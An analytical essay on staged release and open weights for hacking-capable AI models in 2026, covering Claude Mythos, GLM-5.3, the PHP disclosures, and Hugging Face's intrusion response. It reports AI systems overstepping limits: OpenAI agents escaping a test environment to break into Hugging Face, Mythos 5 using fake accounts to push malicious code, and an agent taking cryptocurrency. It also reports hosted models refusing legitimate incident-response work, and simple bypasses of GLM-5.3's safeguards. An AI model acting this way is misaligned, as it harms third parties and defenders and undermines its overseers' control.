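Almost all the evidence behind these calculations comes from computer security. In that field, delaying publication by several months can permanently reduce what attackers can do, because each patch removes a flaw from every machine that installs it.

Defence against biological threats is slower and less direct. Even with access to a model that can help someone design a pathogen, defenders can't know which pathogen an attacker will choose, and nobody can make people immune to all of them. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. If a biological defence took 11 months on average and attackers again needed 5.5 months to find a substitute, the defence would be ready first only 27% of the time with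 a six-month window and 33% with an unlimited one.

Even that may be optimistic, since work on a vaccine can't begin until somebody knows what it should protect against. Defenders could use a delay for more general measures, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, wider monitoring for new diseases and stockpiles of protective equipment. But these require laboratories, factories and the cooperation of many governments, and early access to an AI model speeds up only part of the work.

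Biological attacks also take longer to prepare, because attackers need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a model's advice. This gives the authorities more chances to stop them, but a single successful attack could spread far beyond its target and cause deaths that no later fix could undo.

It is hard to justify publishing the weights of a model with dangerous biological skills after a fixed period of controlled access. Controlled access can keep those skills from opportunists for as long as no comparable open-weight model exists, even if defenders make little progress. A developer that wants to publish weights for other uses can train a separate version without the dangerous material.

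## The 2026 test: from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company withheld the model from general release and launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access for defensive work. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with similar skills.

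For about 20 weeks, chosen defenders had a better hacking model than anyone could download. This was close to the defender-first window that Commey and Landolt and colleagues modelled, and it fell between the 12 and 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic never published the weights, so a rival decided when the window closed.

### From April to August

Anthropic's April announcement, quoted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), warned that AI cyber capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences could be severe.

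Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after Mythos Preview. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 only about level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, but security researchers worried because it cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

In July, American and British government institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 41 tasks from ExploitBench. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article that strongly favours open weights. The defenders' lead still looked large then.

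Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It had made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, partly on hacking tasks in controlled environments. The new model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4%, and its ability to build attacks improved more than Z.ai had intended. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia was not a neutral judge, because it wrote its risk framework for open-weight models together with Z.ai.

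During the hold, Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for selected partners and verified users, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* explains. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names two Chinese universities and six Chinese security firms and laboratories that worked on the tests. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

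With the illustrative figures used earlier for Commey's formula, only about 9% of defenders would finish repairs within two weeks. The hold was also incomplete, because Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the main model were due. The weights of GLM-5.2, the starting point for GLM-5.3, had been public since June, so another well-equipped laboratory could already have tried similar training.

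Some of Z.ai's safeguards, which screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, would not come with a downloaded copy. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights.

### What the head start achieved

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own study of the Chinese model, reports that Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The figure does not measure how many were repaired.

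Sometimes only a small fraction of possible flaws are confirmed. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the paper that introduced CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. In that paper, 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities after human review. That ratio probably doesn't apply to Glasswing, whose partners may have counted only flaws they had already checked. OpenAI's Daybreak may be a better guide to the later steps, as maintainers had accepted only about one repair for every four possible flaws.

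Z.ai's numbers also need careful reading. It reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, but news reports differ on how serious the partners' findings were. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high in severity, while Axios reported more than 1,000 as high or critical.

The clearest evidence that early access led to repairs comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla used Mythos to make about 14 months' worth of security fixes in 30 days, including one for a 20-year-old flaw. Ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger some of the flaws. Mozilla had not proved that an attacker could exploit all of them in practice, but removing them was still worthwhile.

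Mozilla is an unusually favourable case because it has experienced security engineers and can send updates directly to its users. Most software has neither advantage. PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, still had two critical flaws in October, six months after Glasswing began.

Some of the flaws Glasswing found would have been found without it. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, but if its claim was even partly right, the number of flaws found under Glasswing overstates what the programme added.

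After the release of GLM-5.3 Flash, the software developer jyn argued in *a year to fix security* that time was running out for Glasswing and Daybreak, and that the hard part left was deploying the fixes. This fits the evidence from both programmes better than the idea that defenders mainly lacked a good enough model.

### How capable is GLM-5.3?

How far the window had closed depends on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's study found that it nearly does. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

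Anthropic stands to benefit from a finding that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. It sells competing models, so it would gain if governments restricted open-weight rivals, and the finding helps it defend its decision to withhold Mythos Preview. However, Z.ai's own tests also suggested that the model was skilled, though Z.ai had a reason to advertise that skill.

On CyberGym, Z.ai measured 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, the two American models scored 78.0% and 76.5%, far ahead of GLM-5.3's 54.4%. Judging by these scores, GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Mythos 5 is also newer than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's study and Z.ai's scores may both be right.

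Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap. Barry's index for the research organisation Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview was announced. On that measure, Glasswing's partners still had some lead when the GLM-5.3 weights came out. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for earlier models, so the difference between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results is within the range that different tests produce.

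Government testers had no product to sell, though the American ones work for a government competing with China over AI. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Z.ai had itself measured a similar rise.

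Irregular, an AI security research company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. In 13 simulated scenarios drawn from real incidents, the model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Completing a scenario at least once doesn't show how reliably the model could repeat the attack. Irregular's business also benefits when customers take such threats seriously.

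Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training, a problem that affects other people's results. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model had used remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Sometimes the code supplied an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even after the researchers told it not to.

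A model that remembers the original version of a program can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. This method would not help it find an unknown flaw in the original, so high scores on tests built from public code may exaggerate a model's ability to discover new flaws. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily inflate GLM-5.3's scores relative to theirs.

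### Epoch AI's test on Firefox and Chrome

Epoch AI used real software, the Firefox browser. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the fix can appear in the public code before users receive it, which gives attackers time to study it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay while working offline, with only the information that was public when each version came out.

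The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model failed against Google's Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on the attempt.

Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for the model to work in. A criminal would have to do some of that preparation too, so $1,000 is the price of another attack once the system exists. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a separate unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

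This result complicates the case for defender-first access, because Firefox had been one of its successes. Repairing hundreds of flaws protects users once the updates arrive, but until then each published repair can direct an attacker to a flaw that users still have. The delay between publishing a repair and updating users matters more as programmes like Glasswing produce more repairs. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep repairs private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that was not fast enough for Firefox in this test.

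The researchers' result applies to one open-weight model and two browsers, and they made no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Closed models can do the same work if their filters allow it.

### How the safeguards performed

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a rival's, and others have found ways past its filters, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. But tests by other groups support the finding about GLM-5.3. Irregular's tests produced no refusals. Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise and met no refusals from Z.ai or any other company hosting the model.

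The failure on Z.ai's own service matters because Z.ai could have monitored requests there. The model must be somewhat permissive to help defenders, but this permissiveness also means a criminal could have used the hosted model in the same way, without downloading anything.

Commey assumed, as a baseline, that safeguards on open weights would stop 62% of opportunistic misuse. GLM-5.3's safeguards seem too weak to stop nearly that much, although a bypass rate in a test doesn't measure the share of people who give up. That would make its release more like Commey's "minimally restricted" policy, which scored worst of the four at the baseline values.

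### October 2026

In October developers and government agencies disclosed so many serious security problems that experts began to call the month "Black October". The two flaws in PHP were among the worst, because they could let an attacker take over the computer that runs a website. One had been in the code for 14 years, and somebody had noticed it in 2024 but had not thought it important.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, recounts how researchers found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model. They told PHP's maintainers privately, and the PHP Foundation planned to publish the fix on 21 October. Dan Lorenc, whose team helped test the fix, first heard that something was coming on the Friday before. That night, his team independently found one of the flaws using a frontier model and a very basic request. For people with such a model, knowing that PHP had a serious flaw was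 almost enough to find it.

Lorenc later decided to ship repaired versions before the agreed time, and the embargo broke more than six hours early. Some websites shut down or stopped accepting posts while they waited for the official repair. Attacks on the Internet Archive began soon after the announcement, and it briefly went offline. Its staff used Claude, a hosted model, to write fixes for older versions of PHP, and used models running on their own machines to simulate attacks.

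The broken embargo probably did less damage than it first seemed, because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Amazon reported attacks as early as 17 October, four days before the planned disclosure. On 21 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had seen no exploitation. Five days later it listed the flaws as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*.

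Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made it cheaper to find and exploit old flaws, but that defence has not sped up. Yang thinks this gap may be temporary, since AI could eventually install repairs automatically.

### Which models caused harm?

The October incidents give little reason to blame GLM-5.3, even though they came less than two months after its weights were made public. In the best-documented ones, the AI was a hosted or internal model, and in some the harm was slight or never happened.

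In a July test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainers, who refused. An OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency that did not belong to it, though the tokens came from a test network and had little value. A Claude model collected election statistics from the state of Georgia without being asked, but the data turned out to be public.

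The most expensive incident was the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reported the FBI's attribution in November. The attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal pointed out that the tool was one of Binance's own and argued that the other steps needed no AI.

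| Incident | Where AI came in | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| PHP flaws, October | Researchers found them with GPT-5.6 Sol and another frontier model | Attacks on unrepaired sites; some sites went offline |
| AISI test, disclosed in October | Claude Mythos 5 acted against its instructions | None, according to AISI |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, October | An OpenAI research agent took the tokens | Very small |
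| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | Attackers used open-source AI agents | An automated cyberattack |
| Binance theft, October | Attackers hijacked Binance's own AI tool | About $6.3 billion |

The attack on Taiwan comes closest to showing harm from open models. But an open-source agent (the software that lets a model take actions) can run on a closed model, and the security firm Dream reported the attack before the GLM-5.3 weights were available.

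This record is probably biased against closed models. When somebody misuses a hosted model, the provider has logs and may publish what it finds. AI companies have also disclosed several incidents involving their own agents. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware leaves no such logs, and investigators who find a break-in may be unable to tell which model helped, if any did. Finding few attacks traced to open-weight models is therefore weaker evidence of safety than finding few traced to hosted models would be.

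### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

On 6 October Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, and that more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence that much had changed. In his view, an open Mythos would have increased the number of security incidents and been bad for society, but would have sped up an existing trend rather than caused a sudden break.

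Lambert was answering alarming forecasts. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, and Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Lambert regarded the warnings about open-weight models as a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm, and he expected it to prove false.

Lambert was right that the most extreme forecasts had not come true, but his inference from August to an open release of Mythos Preview in April is much less secure. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent months repairing software with Mythos Preview and other models. In April, Firefox, for example, had not yet received most of its 14 months' worth of fixes. If those repairs prevented attacks, the head start that Lambert thought unnecessary is part of the reason for a quiet September.

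A month is also a short time. The Binance thieves prepared for longer than that. How much a quiet month should change anyone's mind depends on the chance that a serious attack would have both happened and come to light by then. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that the GLM-5.3 weights will cause severe harm. If they do, suppose there is a 20% chance of a publicly traced attack within the first month or so. Seeing none lowers the belief to

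(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

If the chance of a traced attack had been 80%, the belief would fall to about 17%. Lambert's argument depends on a chance closer to 80%, but the difficulty of tracing open-weight models suggests a lower one.

On 30 October, after the PHP flaws and the first reports from Binance, Lambert said he still largely stood by his original argument but was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for what he now described as an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe. He pointed to Epoch AI's Firefox result as a reason for some calm, since an attacker with a working exploit must still get people to visit the page.

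Mowshowitz saw the same month as a narrow escape. He compared the PHP flaw to the Y2K bug, which could have done great damage if programmers had not repaired so many systems beforehand. He also expected many websites to disappear permanently. On this view, limited harm is evidence that defenders worked hard and were lucky. But limited harm can't count against the argument unless its supporters say how much damage they would have expected without the repairs.

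In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security writer Saxe argued that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, and that a private model which can help with many tasks could change the whole business of cybercrime, even if it is weaker than Mythos. If Saxe is right, there should be more ordinary attacks, at lower cost, and few spectacular ones. Figures on fraud, ransom payments or the price of stolen access would test this better than counts of famous break-ins.

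Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in August that open-weight models with advanced hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Lambert also forecast an acceleration, and the two mainly differ over how bad it would be and whether it would justify restricting the weights. Counting October's incidents can't settle that disagreement, because it is partly about what society gains from open models.

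An article in Lawfare argued, more practically, that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk, because keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". The GLM-5.3 weights came out 20 weeks after Mythos Preview, which supports the claim that restrictions don't last. But Mozilla's repairs are evidence that even a short restriction can be worth having.

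Better records could narrow the disagreement. For each serious flaw that attackers try to exploit, investigators could record whether GLM-5.3 can find it, whether a Glasswing partner had repaired it before the end of August, and how many targets had installed the repair. If many attempts failed because of repairs from that period, the head start prevented real attacks. If attackers mostly succeeded by exploiting flaws that nobody in the programme had looked for, or flaws whose repairs users had not yet installed, an open release of Mythos in April might have made less difference than its critics feared.

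## What staged release costs those left outside

While Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, most other software maintainers had to work with weaker tools. Critics of staged release argue that AI developers should not decide who gets the stronger ones. They point to defenders who could not get help in an emergency, customers who lost a model overnight, and the power a few companies gain by controlling access.

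### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the American company that runs a large download site for AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. The intruder then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. An AI system that sorts security alerts detected the activity.

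Hugging Face's security team investigated an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents, whose actions were logged in a record of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried to have leading hosted models read the record, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because it contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own servers and used it to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days.

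Five days after this disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, both with reduced refusals, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI supports part of Hugging Face's story, saying that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact.

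The evidence that hosted models refused comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. In a later report, quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". This is consistent with Anthropic's published rules, which block some security work by default even though it has legitimate uses. Hugging Face did not report that the refusals made the damage worse.

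Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, had a similar experience, though not in an emergency. Ng (2026) recounts in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that his team asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check the code of OpenWorker, an AI agent it had just released. OpenAI's tool mapped out possible attacks and then refused to go further, while Anthropic's tried to hand the job to a weaker model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code.

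The provider, however, can't easily tell whose code it is. OpenWorker is open source, so an attacker could submit the same files with the same request. Ng was also promoting OpenWorker as a way to use any company's models, but his report, like Hugging Face's, describes a real drawback of filters that screen requests by content with little information about who sent them.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew the broader conclusion that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). This argument about marginal risk holds only where the American model would do the task no better than the Chinese one. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

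Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work, and GLM-5.2 met that need although it was some months behind the frontier. The break-in therefore also does not show that developers should publish their best models immediately.

### Would vetted access have helped?

Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes that relaxed the filters for approved defenders, but OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in. Around then, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said Anthropic would try to answer applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on the Monday after the weekend attack, Anthropic would have aimed to answer by Wednesday, the day before Hugging Face published its findings. Some applicants waited longer, including the security blogger Helton, who reports in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative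 Cyber Content* that approval came a few days after registering.

Approval before the attack would probably have prevented many of Opus's refusals, but the programme did not cover Fable. Even approved users could not get help with activities such as large-scale data theft, and a filter might have mistaken records of a theft for a request to commit one. Anthropic also required approved users to let it retain their data. Hugging Face's records included live credentials, which it did not want to send to another company.

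Anthropic has since changed the programme, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the version in force since 6 October.

| | July 2026 | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Opus and Sonnet | Recent versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet |
| **Responding to a break-in** | Not listed separately | Listed among the uses of the lowest tier, Defense Access |
| **Target for a decision** | Two business days | Two days for Defense Access; two weeks for Red Team Access, with delays |
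| **Data retention** | Required | Required unless the customer has an exemption |
| **After a rejection** | A form for appeals | Reapply after seven days |

The new version would suit Hugging Face much better, provided the company had joined in advance. Anthropic still warns that its filters may block permitted work. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem of the break-in, argued in a post for the SANS Institute that a process for granting exceptions can't replace a model the security team has already tested on its own machines. A company can have both and use the stronger hosted model when its filters and data rules allow.

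### The June 2026 access order

A defender with approved access can still lose it. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US imposed export controls that led the company to suspend both models for everyone. The order barred foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

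The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, which the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted by Fortune, called "certain trusted partners". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer.

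Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how the suspension affected defenders. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies had been using it to find flaws and test defences until the government's order stopped them. More than 100 executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

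The order came after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison.

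Foreign customers learned that their access depended on American policy. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported alarm among European and Canadian leaders. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, said that no government had previously caused general access to a model to be suspended. It predicted that other countries would have more reason to build their own models or turn to less restrictive suppliers.

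Nobody can remotely switch off downloaded weights, which is an advantage for a hospital or a foreign ministry that builds a system on them. But a government can ban the organisations it regulates from using a model. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the company's products. A similar ban on a Chinese open-weight model would stop law-abiding contractors from using even the copies on their own servers, while criminals would ignore it.

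Users who download weights also depend on whoever will publish the next model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that an American company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one. Hugging Face can keep GLM-5.2 for as long as it likes, but the model will become less useful as attackers get better ones, and Z.ai could keep its later models closed. Users may also worry that a foreign developer has hidden a harmful behaviour in the weights. Testing the model in advance reduces that risk but can't rule it out.

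If the Amazon researchers had found a way to draw exceptional hacking skills out of Fable 5, a downloadable version would have been dangerous because it could not have been withdrawn. Defenders are probably safest using the best hosted model for routine work and keeping an older open-weight model ready in case they lose access to the hosted one.

### Who controls AI

If a few companies own every capable model, they decide who may use AI, for what purposes and at what price. Publishing a model lets people outside those companies use it on their own terms and influence how the technology develops. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues took this benefit seriously, but they thought the risks of publishing some highly capable models could outweigh it, and they looked for other ways to share control.

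Staged release can concentrate power further. Anthropic's early partners for Mythos Preview included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, already among the industry's most powerful companies. A small security firm left outside has to compete with companies that have a better model, and it depends on a developer's goodwill to get access.

The main reply is that open weights do little for people without large computing resources. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast. At one byte each, they would just fit on ten H100 chips, which would cost $250,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues used. Hugging Face could switch to GLM-5.2 in the middle of an attack because it already had suitable servers, which most small companies don't have.

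This reply is only partly right, because small users can rent access to a model. GLM-5.2's licence allows almost any use, so any cloud company can offer the model, and a customer who dislikes one company's prices or rules can use it through another. A user of Fable 5 can't do that, since every seller of Fable 5 depends on Anthropic. Open weights therefore give a developer less control over its users, even those who own no special hardware.

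Published weights do much less to spread the ability to build AI. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can adapt it but can't train its successor without very large amounts of money, chips and data. Widder, Whittaker and West made this point about the industry as a whole. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) separates four things that people want to share more widely: the use of AI, its development, its profits and decisions about how to govern it. Published weights mostly help with use and somewhat with development. They give the public no say in what a company trains next or whether it publishes the result.

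Ng also accuses developers of closed models of exaggerating danger to win regulations that would hurt their competitors, and Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) cites their lobbying against open-weight models. These companies would profit from such rules, just as Hugging Face and Ng benefit from the spread of open models. But a company's motive for giving a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true. Tests by organisations that sell neither kind of model, such as AISI, are better evidence.

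### What local control is good for

Hugging Face's investigation is a documented example of the privacy gained by running a model oneself. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed there. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic required data retention even from organisations that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse, and an attacker would value the same privacy that Hugging Face did. Anthropic is working on a partial solution that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

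Open-weight models can also be cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost little more than half as much as Claude Opus in AISI's long hacking test, though a lower price saves money only if the model can do the job. The seller of a closed model can change its terms without competition from other sellers of the same model. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic let subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on it, and planned to start charging separately for all use a few days later.

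The Thai project Typhoon is a good example of local adaptation. In 2023 its developers took Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and trained it further on Thai text. They reported that the result matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 in Thai and needed far fewer tokens to represent the same text, which makes it cheaper to run. They did not have to persuade a foreign company that Thai was worth the effort. But they also did not need a model with dangerous skills, so projects like this can continue even if the few models that have such skills are held back.

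Open weights also help independent safety researchers, whose work on such models revealed much about how weak trained refusals are. A hosted model may not give them reliable answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers called Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research "secret sabotage". A researcher who gets a poor answer under such a policy can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the provider has restricted it. Giving researchers the kind of supervised access proposed for auditors would solve much of this problem, but only for those the developer admits.

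### Making exclusion fairer

When admission criteria are public, applicants can prepare for them and outsiders can see whom they exclude. Anthropic now publishes detailed criteria. For example, a small firm that tests clients' security can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A newer firm with skilled but uncertified staff would struggle. Anthropic says that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, so rejected applicants may still not know why they failed. It could fix this by giving reasons and publishing how many applications it accepts and rejects by country and type of organisation.

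In the July version of its programme, Anthropic admitted that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake, and offered them an appeal form. In the current version, it invites them to reapply after seven days. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four days, less than that wait. An organisation under attack needs someone who can grant temporary access within hours, perhaps after a national cybersecurity agency confirms the emergency. For ordinary rejections, an outside reviewer would be more convincing than the staff who made the first decision.

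A developer that chooses which defenders get access may favour its customers and avoid its critics. The neutral release board proposed in 2021 would reduce that temptation, and it could look for neglected software that many people depend on, including projects whose maintainers never apply. Letting a single government choose creates a different bias. When the US government eased its June order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and Anthropic had to keep negotiating for its foreign partners. Anthropic now works with the US government to review every application for its highest tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids. A board with members from several countries would be fairer to foreign operators, though it would probably be slower and would need access to sensitive information.

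In an earlier stage of its programme for defenders, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to use its models. At AISI's estimate of $85 for a long run with Opus, this would pay for about 118,000 runs. The grants could help volunteers who maintain important software, but they also need time to check the findings and write fixes. That work seems to take longer than finding flaws, judging by OpenAI's Daybreak figures, so a grant that also pays for their time would probably protect more users than one of the same size that covers only queries.

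A fixed date for wider release prevents a temporary privilege from becoming permanent and lets excluded organisations plan. It is easiest to justify for hosted access, since the provider can restrict access again if misuse rises. Wider hosted access would reach many of the defenders left out of the first stage, though it would not give them the privacy or independence of a downloaded copy. Promising to publish the weights on a certain day is riskier, because the developer might discover a new danger the week before. The developer could instead commit to announcing a decision that day and, if it decides to wait, explaining what evidence would change its mind.

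## Rules for deciding what may be released

A developer that promises to announce a release decision on a set date still needs a rule for making that decision. Most developers write their own rules, so one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. Researchers have proposed common rules, and the American and Chinese governments have turned to export controls, which governments have long used to limit foreign sales of weapons and computer chips.

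### Three proposals

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote the paper in July 2025 and released it as a preprint in February 2026. Under their proposal, government AI safety institutes would set thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable to science, the developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to health data. The developer could also offer a sandbox, an isolated system in which researchers run experiments without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these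 arrangements.

Verified downloads are probably the weakest part of this plan, given that Meta failed to restrict access to its first LLaMA model. A sandbox avoids this problem because researchers never receive a file they could pass on.

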